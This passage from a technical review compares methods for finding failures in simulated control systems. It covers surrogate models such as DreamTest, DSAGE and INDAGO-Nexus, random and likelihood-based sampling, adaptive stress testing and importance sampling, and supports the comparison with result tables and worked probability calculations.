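Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged scenarios that fail, and recall is the share of all failures that the model flags. Flagging more scenarios raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the overall failure rate for a random one.

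DreamTest was compared with five older surrogates on scenarios held back from the training logs. Two were from INDAGO, its classifier and a regressor that predicts how severe a failure will be. The other three were the types used in SAMOTA.

| Surrogate | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| INDAGO classifier | 0.074 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| INDAGO regressor | 0.048 | 0.136 | 0.197 |
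| Gaussian process | 0.058 | 0.152 | 0.242 |
| Polynomial | 0.058 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.239 |
| Random ranking | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |

DreamTest has the highest average in every task, although its lead over the polynomial on the humanoid is not statistically significant. The paper's headline gains over the best older surrogate are 97%, 12% and 39%. These match the results on labels from re-running the final controller, where DreamTest scored 0.120, 0.198 and 0.422. The gains are larger on the logged labels in the table, at 111%, 18% and 49%.

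These scores are still low. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 84% of the parking scenarios that DreamTest flags as failures actually pass, as do about 61% in the driving task, so a team could not treat its predictions as test results. But choosing which scenarios to run requires accurate predictions only at the top of the ranking, and with 50 runs per task, the best searches with DreamTest found 12 to 22 new failures on average. The comparison is also weak evidence about SAMOTA as a complete method, because each surrogate was fitted once and not refitted during the search.

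DreamTest has more data than competing methods because it uses the records of every step. Xu and colleagues removed or shortened the imagined episode to test whether it also matters.

| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| One imagined episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Half the episode length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
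| No imagined steps | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Separate classifier on the model's encoding of the scenario | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The last row is the most informative because that version learned from the same records but didn't predict how an episode would unfold. It did much worse on the driving task and almost as well on the humanoid. Xu and colleagues think this is because the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls, whereas a car's success depends on how it handles one bend after another.

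The imagined episodes are rough. After 30 steps, their average error in standard deviations was 0.62 for parking, 0.48 for the humanoid and 0.55 for driving. Predicting the average training episode gave errors of 0.91, 0.53 and 0.60, so the world model was clearly better only for parking. In the driving task, an imagined car may also continue past the point where the real one crashes. The model can still rank scenarios usefully if such errors affect safe and dangerous roads in a similar way.

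A single world model takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, compared with less than ten minutes for INDAGO's classifier, and an ensemble of ten multiplies that time. A team would notice the extra training time if its simulator were fast, but hardly at all if it were slow.

### Failures that a surrogate hides

The most serious objection to searching by predicted risk is that the search can miss failures that the surrogate wrongly predicts as passes. It avoids those scenarios, so no simulation exposes the error, whereas a single run is enough to expose a wrongly predicted failure. Refitting the surrogate may not help, because the new data come from places where it already predicted failures.

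At a failure rate of 1.4%, a pool of 3,000 parking scenarios contains about 42 failures. The 50 scenarios that DreamTest's ensemble ranked highest included 6.6 new failures on average, which would leave about 35 undiscovered. Random sampling would miss more failures in 50 runs, but its misses would not be concentrated where the ensemble's predictions are wrong.

Advocates of surrogates have three replies. One is to reward uncertainty, as the acquisition rule of a Gaussian process does. This sends some runs to unfamiliar scenarios, but with dozens of parameters almost every scenario is far from the finished runs, so uncertainty is high nearly everywhere and gives little guidance. The interval used by Jodat and colleagues offers less protection because it is equally wide in regions with many runs and in regions with none.

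Another reply is to use an ensemble of models and run the scenarios where their predictions differ. This works when the models predict different outcomes where data is missing. But models trained on the same log are missing the same data, and can all be wrong in the same way. DreamTest averages the scores of its ten models and doesn't use the differences between them to choose which scenarios to run.

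Xu and colleagues tested predictions outside the training data. For parking slots that were never targets in the training data, DreamTest scored a random failure higher than a random pass 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for INDAGO's classifier was only 43%, so it tended to steer a search away from failures. DreamTest's figure was 81% when the car started outside its usual range of positions. How well a model extrapolates therefore depends on what is new about the scenario, and a tester can't know this in advance for every kind of difference from the training data.

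The remaining reply is that the simulator checks every reported failure. This keeps false alarms out of the results, but it can't reveal failures that the search skipped. To measure those, a tester has to run scenarios that the model predicts will pass. Xu and colleagues did this by re-running logged scenarios, but the re-runs took about 400 times the budget of one search. With a slow simulator, a team could check only a small random sample of the predicted passes.

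A surrogate can also correctly predict failures that nobody needs to find. Jodat and colleagues tested an autopilot that had to reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. It failed when the pilot kept the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds, but according to its handbook, the aircraft can't climb under those conditions. In the original emergency-braking study, some of the recorded failures involved pedestrians walking into the side of the car. A search guided by predicted risk will keep returning to such cases unless the oracle or the parameter limits exclude them.

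More accurate prediction doesn't prevent this kind of repetition and may even increase it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why the genetic algorithm with DreamTest mostly returned known failures in the driving task. The model may have predicted the dangerous area around a known failing road so precisely that the search stayed there. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search leave the area and find other kinds of failure.

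## The case for combining prediction and variety

A search for variety simulates many scenarios that turn out to be harmless, while a search guided by predicted risk tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Combining the two might reduce both problems. A surrogate model can predict both how badly a run will go and what it will look like, such as how long the task will take and how far the robot will travel. A quality-diversity search can then use these predictions to fill its archive and simulate only selected candidates. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, argues that the surrogate also benefits, because it needs varied training data, which a search for variety produces.

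### Surrogate-assisted quality diversity

*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) introduced DSAGE, a method that keeps two archives. The predicted archive holds scenarios that only the surrogate has assessed, and the true archive holds scenarios that the simulator has run.

1. Simulate some random scenarios and train the surrogate on the results.
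2. Run a quality-diversity algorithm such as MAP-Elites with the surrogate in place of the simulator. File each candidate in the predicted archive under its predicted features, and keep the one with the highest predicted quality in each cell.
3. Divide the predicted archive into blocks of neighbouring cells and pick one scenario at random from each block.
4. Simulate these scenarios, file them in the true archive under their actual features and quality, and add them to the training data.
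5. Retrain the surrogate, empty the predicted archive and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Simulating the whole predicted archive in step 4 would use up the budget in a few rounds, leaving few chances to correct the surrogate's errors by retraining it. Emptying the archive in step 5 also matters because, according to Nikolaidis, each retrained surrogate tends to lead to different cells of the true archive, and together the rounds cover it densely.

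DSAGE's surrogate predicts in two stages. One network predicts how often the agent will visit each square of its surroundings, and another uses the resulting map to predict the quality and features. Nikolaidis calls the intermediate map essential for good performance. DreamTest's imagined episodes serve a similar purpose, although they also predict the order of events.

Bhatt and colleagues tested DSAGE in two games, with a learned agent that walks through mazes and a planning program that plays Super Mario levels. In both games, DSAGE did significantly better than quality-diversity search without a surrogate. The quality of a maze was 1 if it had a solution and 0 if not, and the quality of a Mario level was the share of it that the program completed, so neither measure rewarded failure. The tests show that a surrogate can speed up a search for variety, but not that it helps to find defects.

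The loop partly addresses the objection that a search guided by a surrogate will miss failures the surrogate wrongly predicts as passes. DSAGE simulates scenarios from all over the predicted archive, including cells where the surrogate predicts that even the worst candidate is harmless, so the simulations reveal some of the wrong predictions. This helps less within a single cell, because the search keeps only the candidate that the surrogate rates highest.

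### A robot arm working with a person

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) used the method to look for failures in two tasks. The first was the joystick task that Fontaine and Nikolaidis had studied earlier. In the second, a simulated person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the two can't work on the same package at once. The robot predicts from the person's hand movements which package they want and heads for a different one. The search varies the packages' positions to find arrangements that make the work take a long time, up to a limit of 100 seconds.

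They tested two versions of the method. SAS uses CMA-MAE, the search with gradually rising thresholds, in step 2. DSAS also uses the fact that the surrogate is a neural network, which allows the program to calculate how its predictions change with each parameter. It creates a new scenario θ′ from an existing one, θ, with the formula

θ′ = θ + c₀∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + c₂∇m₂(θ),

where f is the predicted quality and m₁ and m₂ are the predicted features. Each gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space in which that prediction rises fastest. A positive c₀ therefore makes the predicted run worse, and c₁ and c₂ move it across the grid. The search only has to find good values for three coefficients, however many parameters a scenario has. It could not do this with the simulator alone, which provides no gradients.

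The table shows the QD-score (the sum of the quality over all filled cells) after 10,000 simulated runs. The figures for SAS and DSAS are averages of five trials, and the others are averages of ten.

| Task and features | Random | MAP-Elites | CMA-MAE | SAS | DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick: distance between objects; deviation in the person's path | 9,647 | 11,758 | 17,972 | 21,043 | 21,400 |
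| Packages: smallest distance between them; robot's highest confidence in a wrong guess | 62,377 | 67,731 | 87,400 | 112,962 | 106,875 |
| Packages: length of the robot's path; time spent waiting | 13,856 | 18,435 | 15,612 | 18,734 | 19,262 |

The better surrogate method scored 1.4 to 2.2 times as high as random sampling, but much of that lead comes from the search algorithm. SAS runs CMA-MAE inside its loop, so the difference between their scores is the fairest measure of the surrogate's contribution. Adding the surrogate raised the score by 17%, 29% and 20% in the three tests. In the joystick task, replacing MAP-Elites with CMA-MAE raised it by 53%, about three times as much as adding the surrogate did.

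In the last test, neither SAS nor DSAS was significantly better than plain MAP-Elites. Bhatt and colleagues explain that small random changes in the packages' positions easily produce different path lengths, so MAP-Elites could fill many cells without guidance.

Only 2% to 4% of the surrogate's predictions matched a scenario's true archive cell, and the average error was between 6 and 11 cells. The method tolerates such errors because the predictions only determine which scenarios to simulate. Scenarios spread over the predicted archive still landed in many different cells of the true archive.

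Large prediction errors are more dangerous because a search will exploit them. As in Q-DEG, the program repairs invalid candidates, here by moving packages back onto the table, and normally subtracts a penalty for the repair from the predicted quality. Without that penalty, the search drifted towards extreme positions where the predictions were meaningless, and none of the SAS or DSAS trials could finish.

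The benefit also depends on what the search varies. In another test, the search could change the person's speed and how rationally they moved, as well as the packages' positions. SAS scored 120,790 and CMA-MAE 120,687, while DSAS scored 106,573. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that the person's behaviour affects a run much more than the packages' positions do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. This is a serious limitation for testing robots that work with people, since the tester often wants to know how the robot handles unusual behaviour.

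Whether a surrogate saves time depends on how long a simulation takes. In the package task, where a run lasts a couple of minutes, the surrogate methods reached high scores in less time. In the joystick task, where a run lasts a few seconds, training and querying the surrogate took more time than it saved. Both surrogate methods were already ahead early in the 10,000 runs, but a team that could run only 50 or 100 simulations would have very little data to train a surrogate unless it already had a log of earlier runs.

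Two of the failures show why it helps to choose features that relate to causes. In one, from the test with path length and waiting time, the robot wrongly guessed where the person was going, set off for the same package and had to travel back to another one. Bhatt and colleagues also wanted an example of a delay with a different cause. In the other package test, one axis of the grid was the robot's confidence in a wrong guess, so they could pick a slow run where this confidence was low. The robot never gave a wrong package a probability above 0.3 in that run, but its straight path took the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan a new route. A list of the slowest runs alone would not have shown which delays were not caused by a wrong guess.

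### INDAGO-Nexus

Bartlett and colleagues started with a search guided by predicted risk and added variety to it. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, uses INDAGO's failure classifier but gives each scenario e two scores:

- O₁ = s(e), the predicted probability that the controller fails;
- O₂ = Div(e, E), the distance between e and the set E of scenarios the tool has already chosen.

The tool maximises both scores as follows:

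1. Create a population of 50 scenarios from failures in the controller's training log.
2. Breed new scenarios for up to 50 generations, using only the two scores to select them.
3. When the Pareto front stops improving or the generations run out, add one scenario from the front to E.
4. Start again with a new population. The distances now include the scenario just added.
5. After a set number of rounds, run every scenario in E in the simulator.

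Unlike DSAGE, INDAGO-Nexus never retrains its surrogate, because it runs the simulator only at the end. It also measures variety differently, by comparing the scenarios' parameters rather than the controller's predicted behavior in them.

Bartlett and colleagues tried two distance measures. One is the average Euclidean distance to the scenarios in E. The other compresses the parameters with PCA and then measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. They combined each measure with two search algorithms, NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA, which adapts its selection to the shape of the Pareto front.

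They also compared two rules for picking the scenario in step 3. Suppose the front contains scenarios with a predicted failure probability of 0.95 and a distance of 1, a probability of 0.90 and a distance of 6, and a probability of 0.40 and a distance of 7. The highest-risk rule picks the scenario at 0.95, although it is almost a repeat of an earlier choice. The knee-point rule picks the one at 0.90, because switching to the first scenario would raise the probability by 0.05 but reduce the distance by 5, and switching to the third would increase the distance by 1 but lower the probability by 0.5.

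For the main comparison with INDAGO, they ran INDAGO-Nexus with AGE-MOEA, Euclidean distance and the knee-point rule. They ran each tool 50 times on the parking, humanoid and driving controllers. The table shows medians for parking and driving, and includes the same version of INDAGO-Nexus with the highest-risk rule instead of the knee-point rule. Scenario entropy is based on clusters of similar scenarios, and behaviour entropy on the clusters of execution traces that also define distinct failures.

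| Task | Tool | Distinct failures | Scenario entropy | Behaviour entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INDAGO | 5 | 0% | 49% |
| Parking | INDAGO-Nexus, knee point | 7 | 64% | 62% |
| Parking | INDAGO-Nexus, highest risk | 4 | 12% | 40% |
| Driving | INDAGO | 3 | 62% | 34% |
| Driving | INDAGO-Nexus, knee point | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |
| Driving | INDAGO-Nexus, highest risk | 6 | 75% | 65% |

The parking result is the clearest evidence for combining prediction and variety. INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures in total than INDAGO (a median of 10 against 14.5) but more distinct ones, and the latter difference was statistically significant. With the highest-risk rule, however, INDAGO-Nexus found only 7 failures and 4 distinct ones, both fewer than INDAGO. The improvement therefore depended on picking a scenario that scored well on both objectives, not just on adding a second objective.

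In driving, the difference between 5.5 and 3 distinct failures was also significant, but the results varied greatly between runs. The interquartile range for INDAGO-Nexus was 6, larger than the median. Its behaviour entropy had an interquartile range of about 80 percentage points, so in at least a quarter of the runs the entropy was about 20% or lower. A team that runs the tool once could easily get a much less varied set of failures than in the median run.

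On the humanoid, each tool found a median of one distinct failure. INDAGO found two failures in total and INDAGO-Nexus found one. These numbers are too small to show an advantage for either tool, and they don't support the paper's claim that INDAGO-Nexus consistently outperforms INDAGO.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure between 18% and 67% sooner than INDAGO, but this comparison is doubtful. The time to a first failure should vary by chance, yet INDAGO's times barely varied, with an interquartile range of at most 0.35 around medians between 150 and 3,252. In the original experiments, INDAGO searched for each scenario for a fixed time, so its reported times may mainly reflect a similar setting. Some of the driving tests also ran on a different, considerably faster computer.

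### Whether varied scenarios produce varied behaviour

Scenarios with different parameters do not always make the controller fail in different ways, although INDAGO-Nexus is based on the assumption that they do. In Biagiola and Tonella's driving experiment, the car failed in much the same way on very different tracks.

The results of INDAGO-Nexus are mixed. In parking, the assumption seems to hold. The knee-point rule gave much higher scenario entropy than the highest-risk rule, along with higher behaviour entropy and more distinct failures. This pattern held for every combination of search algorithm and distance measure. Scenario entropy was between 64% and 73% with the knee-point rule and at most 25% with the highest-risk rule. Behaviour entropy was between 61% and 64% with the knee-point rule and at most 41% with the highest-risk rule.

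In driving, the knee-point rule, which is meant to increase variety, gave less varied tracks than the highest-risk rule and found no more distinct failures. The highest-risk rule found 6 distinct failures and a median of 50 failures in total, so the claim that knee-point selection consistently gives more diverse results is wrong for this task. INDAGO-Nexus produced more varied behaviour than INDAGO but slightly less varied tracks, so its advantage over INDAGO must come from something other than greater track variety, at least as the clusters measure it.

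One possible explanation is that the distance between two tracks is a poor guide to how differently a car will drive on them. A track is a list of 12 commands and values, and some values are lengths while others are angles. Changing a bend by 30 degrees adds much more to the distance than moving it a few units earlier, regardless of which change affects the controller more.

Surrogate-assisted quality diversity can avoid this problem by predicting features of the behaviour, but the human-robot experiments only partly test that advantage. In the joystick task, the program can calculate both features from the scenario before the robot moves, so only the severity is hard to predict. In one of the package tests, one feature describes the robot's behaviour and the other describes the positions of the packages. Both features describe behaviour only in the test with path length and waiting time,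 where SAS and DSAS had no significant advantage over MAP-Elites. The evidence that a surrogate speeds up a search for variety is therefore weaker when the variety is in behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues also didn't sort each method's failures by cause, which Cheng and colleagues did for BehAVExplor.

### INDAGO's stronger setting

Bartlett and colleagues compared their tool with INDAGO's genetic algorithm because that setting had found the most failures in the original study. But *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* recommends INDAGO's hill climber, which found more varied failures. The study's main claims, that INDAGO finds 50% more failures than sampling and that those failures are more diverse, also refer to the hill climber. The table compares the two settings' results, averaged over ten runs.

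| Task | Search | Failures | Behaviour clusters covered | Behaviour entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Hill climber | 13 | 66% | 59% |
| Parking | Genetic algorithm | 27 | 52% | 29% |
| Humanoid | Hill climber | 3 | 80% | 54% |
| Humanoid | Genetic algorithm | 4 | 75% | 44% |
| Driving | Hill climber | 11 | 100% | 87% |
| Driving | Genetic algorithm | 42 | 70% | 13% |

The genetic algorithm was therefore INDAGO's strongest setting for the number of failures, but not for their variety, which INDAGO-Nexus was meant to improve. The hill climber covered 27% more behaviour clusters than the genetic algorithm in parking and 43% more in driving. If it had the same advantage in distinct failures in the newer experiments, INDAGO-Nexus's lead would shrink from 40% to about 10% in parking and from 83% to about 28% in driving. These estimates are rough because the two studies formed their clusters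 separately.

The hill climber achieves this variety without a diversity objective. Each search starts from a single failure in the training log and changes one parameter at a time, so it usually ends near its starting point, and different starting points lead to different failures. The genetic algorithm mixes a population and returns only the scenario with the highest predicted risk, which may come from the same region every time. Biagiola and Tonella point out that the logged failures are diverse because they come from different stages of the controller's training. Starting from random tracks instead of logged failures reduced the hill climber's behaviour entropy in driving from 87% to 26%. Random starting points also reduced it in parking, from 59% to 32%, but made no significant difference on the humanoid.

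Starting from different known failures may therefore produce variety with less computation than optimising for it. It may also return failures that the developers already have. INDAGO-Nexus shares this risk because it starts from the same log but measures distance only from the scenarios it has already chosen, so an exact copy of a logged failure can still count as different.

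## The case for random and likelihood-based sampling

Critics of guided search object that it concentrates tests in a few regions of the search space, and that even a varied list of failures does not show how often each would happen in use. Random sampling avoids this concentration because earlier results do not influence later draws. Likelihood-based methods address frequency by using a model of how often each situation arises.

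### Random sampling against Pareto search

In their valet-parking study, Sorokin and colleagues argue against searching for a Pareto front because the scenarios on it can't cover all the failing scenarios. The parking test scores each run on closeness and speed, so the failing scores fill an area on a graph with those two axes, while the Pareto front is only a curve along the edge of that area. In general, with m scores, the failing region has m dimensions and the front has at most m − 1. NSGA-II ranks a 1.5 m/s near miss below a closer, faster one and tends to drop it, even if the two have different causes.

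This geometric argument applies only to the final front, but a tester can keep every failure found during the search. Sorokin and colleagues did this in their experiments, so their results are better evidence than the argument.

Sorokin and colleagues tested the parking system and a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. In the digit test, the search starts from an image of a 5, stored as a set of curves, and shifts the points that define them. It scores each image in two ways. One score is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. The other is the brightness of the strokes, since faint digits are harder to read. They used 20 starting images for the digit test and three increasingly strict oracles for each system. Each method had 2,000 runs on the parking system and 1,000 on the digits, with ten repetitions.

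They compared random sampling with NSGA-II, OMOPSO and a modified NSGA-II. OMOPSO is a particle swarm method, which moves a group of candidates through the parameter space and pulls them towards the best positions found so far. The modified NSGA-II added an extra score for distance from earlier finds and replaced its worst candidates with random ones in every generation. The table shows the parking results by Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), which is the average distance from a failing grid point to the nearest failure found, so lower is better.

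| Oracle | Share of grid points that fail | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average under every oracle. Its lead over NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loosest and middle oracles but not under the strictest. On the digits, random sampling was significantly better than all three searches under all three oracles.

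Adding diversity to NSGA-II narrowed its gap to random sampling by an average of 52.1% (60.6% for parking and 43.7% for digits). In the parking test, the improvement over plain NSGA-II was significant only under the loosest oracle. Under the two stricter oracles, the diversified search did not differ significantly from random sampling, although ten repetitions can easily miss a moderate difference.

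Random sampling found far fewer failures than NSGA-II but covered the failing region better. In one parking run with the loosest oracle, NSGA-II found 429 failures, its diversified version 137, random sampling 89 and OMOPSO 57. NSGA-II's failures were tightly clustered, while the random ones were scattered across the failing region. With the strictest oracle, NSGA-II found 111 failures and random sampling 10, and the random ones were again more spread out.

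These results are strong evidence that a search can find many failures and still cover the failing regions poorly, but they come from problems that suit random sampling. Both systems have only three parameters, so 2,000 random runs fill the space fairly densely. Between 18% and 27% of the digit grid fails, which makes failures easy to find by chance. CID also favours random sampling, much as a grid favours MAP-Elites, because it gives large failing regions more weight and uniform sampling finds failures in proportion to each region's volume. The study tested only Pareto searches, so it does not show that random sampling would beat MAP-Elites or a surrogate.

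Sorokin and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of random search and genetic algorithms that reached different conclusions. Random search produced more diverse tests than the genetic algorithm NSGA-II on a lane-keeping system, but a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random search on Baidu's Apollo. The two studies measured diversity differently.

NSGA-II does seem to find a first failure sooner than random sampling. On the parking system, it needed an average of 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations under the three oracles, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random sampling. The figure of 5 is doubtful because, if an iteration is a batch of 40 runs as in NSGA-II, random sampling should need only about 1.3 iterations when 3.6% of scenarios fail.

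### How many kinds of failure random tests find

A short calculation shows when random sampling is enough. Suppose that a system has several failure modes, or kinds of failure, and that each random test has probability pᵢ of triggering mode i. A single test misses the mode with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of modes found:

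E[modes found] = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

For three modes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the formula gives these results.

| Random tests | Chance of finding the 0.1 mode | 0.01 mode | 0.001 mode | Expected modes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 4.9% | 1.44 |
| 200 | 100% | 86.6% | 18.1% | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 2.63 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 2.95 |

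The first 50 tests find almost half of the modes on average, and the next 950 add only 1.19 more.

The formula also shows how a guided search can find fewer failure modes than random sampling. If 60% of a guided search's 50 tests trigger the most common mode and none trigger the others, it finds 30 failures but only one mode, while random sampling finds five or six failures and 1.44 modes on average. If another search instead makes each of the two rarer modes ten times as likely and leaves the common one unchanged, its 50 tests find 2.38 modes on average, and random sampling would need about 500 tests to match it. Guidance therefore has to lead the search to rare modes, not just to more examples of the common one.

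To have a 95% chance of finding a mode of probability p, a tester needs about 3/p random tests. That means 29 tests for the 0.1 mode, 299 for the 0.01 mode and 2,995 for the 0.001 mode. At 30 seconds per run, as in the CARLA braking tests, these take about 15 minutes, two and a half hours and 25 hours. At 320 seconds, as in the BeamNG.tech lane-change tests, the 2,995 tests take 11 days. Random sampling is a sensible choice when the budget allows about 3/p tests for the rarest mode that matters.

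The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so random sampling avoids the exponential growth of a grid. Extra parameters make a failure harder to find when it requires several conditions at once. If each of three parameters must lie in a particular tenth of its range, p is one in a thousand. With six such parameters, p is one in a million, and a tester needs about three million runs. The main objection to random sampling is that it uses up any realistic budget without finding such a failure.

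### Estimating a failure rate by random sampling

The probabilities in this calculation depend on how the tester draws scenarios. Uniform sampling gives a pedestrian speed of 2 m/s the same weight as one of 1.4 m/s, although far more people walk at 1.4 m/s. If the tester instead draws from p(x), a model of how often each scenario occurs in use, the share of failing runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability P_fail.

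Random sampling is informative even when it finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, 299 random runs would all pass with a probability of only about 5%, so 299 passes are evidence that the rate is below 1%. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is much looser for rare failures and would require about 18,400 passing runs to support the same claim.

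Measuring a low rate precisely takes many more runs. The relative standard error is about 1/√(nP_fail), so estimating a rate of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is 35 days of simulation.

### Adaptive stress testing

When measuring the failure rate would take too many simulations, a tester can search for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a search can almost always force a failure if it can make anything happen in the simulation. For example, it could make an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for any driving software to avoid a collision. Their method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

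It treats a run as a sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, and so on, such as gusts of wind, a pedestrian's movements or errors in a sensor reading. A model p(xₜ | sₜ) gives the probability density of each disturbance in the current state sₜ of the simulation. The aim is to maximise the product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …

over all sequences that end in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the search as a loop that treats the simulator as a black box:

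1. A reinforcement learning program, the solver, chooses a disturbance for the next time step.
2. The simulator applies it and lets the system under test react.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward based on both, and learns to choose disturbances that earn more.

In the version by Lee and colleagues, each ordinary step earns a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ). A failure earns a fixed bonus, and a run that ends without a failure receives a penalty equal to its closest distance to failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run earns the highest total reward.

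Suppose a pedestrian's sideways acceleration at each step is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Each step then lowers the path's log-likelihood by half the square of its deviation, measured in standard deviations. One sharp swerve of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while four gentle steps of one standard deviation each lower it by 2 in total and produce the same change in speed. The gentle path is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, but a search that ignored likelihood would not favor it.

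*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The solver controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's measurements. In two of the three test situations, the most likely collision found was the pedestrian's fault, and Koren and colleagues concede that such cases give a designer no guidance. The third exposed a weakness in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. To exclude the unhelpful cases, a tester would need an oracle that counts only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of responsibility.

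The study compared Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose disturbances. Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but their own figures show 43% for the situation that exposed the weakness (800,000 steps against 1.85 million). They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in its results. Without that factor, the tree search needed 18,500 steps in that situation.

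Even the efficient solver needs a lot of time with a slow simulator. If a run lasts 100 steps, 800,000 steps amount to 8,000 runs, which would take almost three days at 30 seconds per run.

Koren and colleagues also replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far a disturbance lies from the average. This can reverse the ranking. In the swerve example, the sharp movement now gets a penalty of about 1.6, while the four gentle ones get a total of about 2.8. So when they say the neural network found "more likely" failures, they mean more likely by this substitute score, which doesn't always match the probability model.

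Lee and colleagues had a better basis for their probabilities when they tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For encounters between two aircraft, they used a statistical model learned from radar data from across US airspace. They searched 100 of these encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They ran another 100 searches on encounters between three aircraft, whose starting positions came from a simpler artificial model, and found 25 near mid-air collisions.

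In one case, the system gave all three aircraft the same climb instruction, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. A mechanism that coordinates aircraft in pairs caused the error. The developers already knew of this defect and were addressing it, which is good evidence that the method finds problems that matter to engineers.

A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. Developers could use the same comparison to check a new version of a driving system against the old one. However, the 28 ACAS X failures came from only ten starting situations, so this search also returns clusters of similar failures.

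Adaptive stress testing also doesn't provide a failure rate. A path might have a probability density of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is not the chance of a collision, because every exact path of a continuous system has a tiny density. Obtaining a failure rate requires adding up the probability of all failing paths.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates that total by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. The tester draws N scenarios from a proposal distribution q(x), which favours dangerous ones, and computes

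P̂_fail = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] 1{xᵢ fails}.

The weight p/q reduces the contribution of scenarios that the tester oversamples. If a scenario is 50 times as common under q as it is in real use, each failure in it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The oversampling and the weighting cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failing scenario that p can.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in 1% of crossings, the car hits 20% of these pedestrians, and it never hits anyone else. The failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A thousand runs sampled at the natural frequencies produce two failures on average, and the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.0014, or 71% of the true rate.

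The tester could instead simulate 500 late pedestrians and 500 ordinary ones. About 100 runs fail, and each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is

(100 × 0.02)/1,000 = 0.002.

If the tester draws each run from this half-and-half mixture, the standard error falls to 0.00019, or 9.5% of the true value. Sampling at the natural frequencies would need about 55,000 runs to be as precise. Without the weights, the tester would report a failure rate of 10%, which is 50 times too high.

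This gain depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also hits one in 500 ordinary pedestrians, which raises the true rate to 0.00398. The 500 ordinary runs contain one such failure on average, and its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, almost as much as all 100 late-pedestrian failures combined. There is a 37% chance that the runs contain no such failure, and the estimate is then about half the true rate. The standard error is now 0.0020, the same as with ordinary random sampling, so overlooking one kind of failure has removed the entire gain. If the tester had simulated only late pedestrians, no number of runs would have revealed the error.

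The ideal proposal would contain only failures, in proportion to their natural frequency. Every run would then give exactly the right estimate, but constructing this proposal requires knowing all the failures and P_fail itself. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to approach it through experience:

- The cross-entropy method draws scenarios from a simple distribution, such as a normal one, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, and refits the distribution to them with the appropriate weights. It repeats this until the dangerous scenarios are actual failures.
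- Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If the car comes within 4 metres in 10% of runs, within 2 metres in 10% of those, and hits the pedestrian in 10% of those, the failure rate is 0.1³ = 0.001. At each stage, the method copies the most dangerous scenarios and varies them slightly before measuring the next share.

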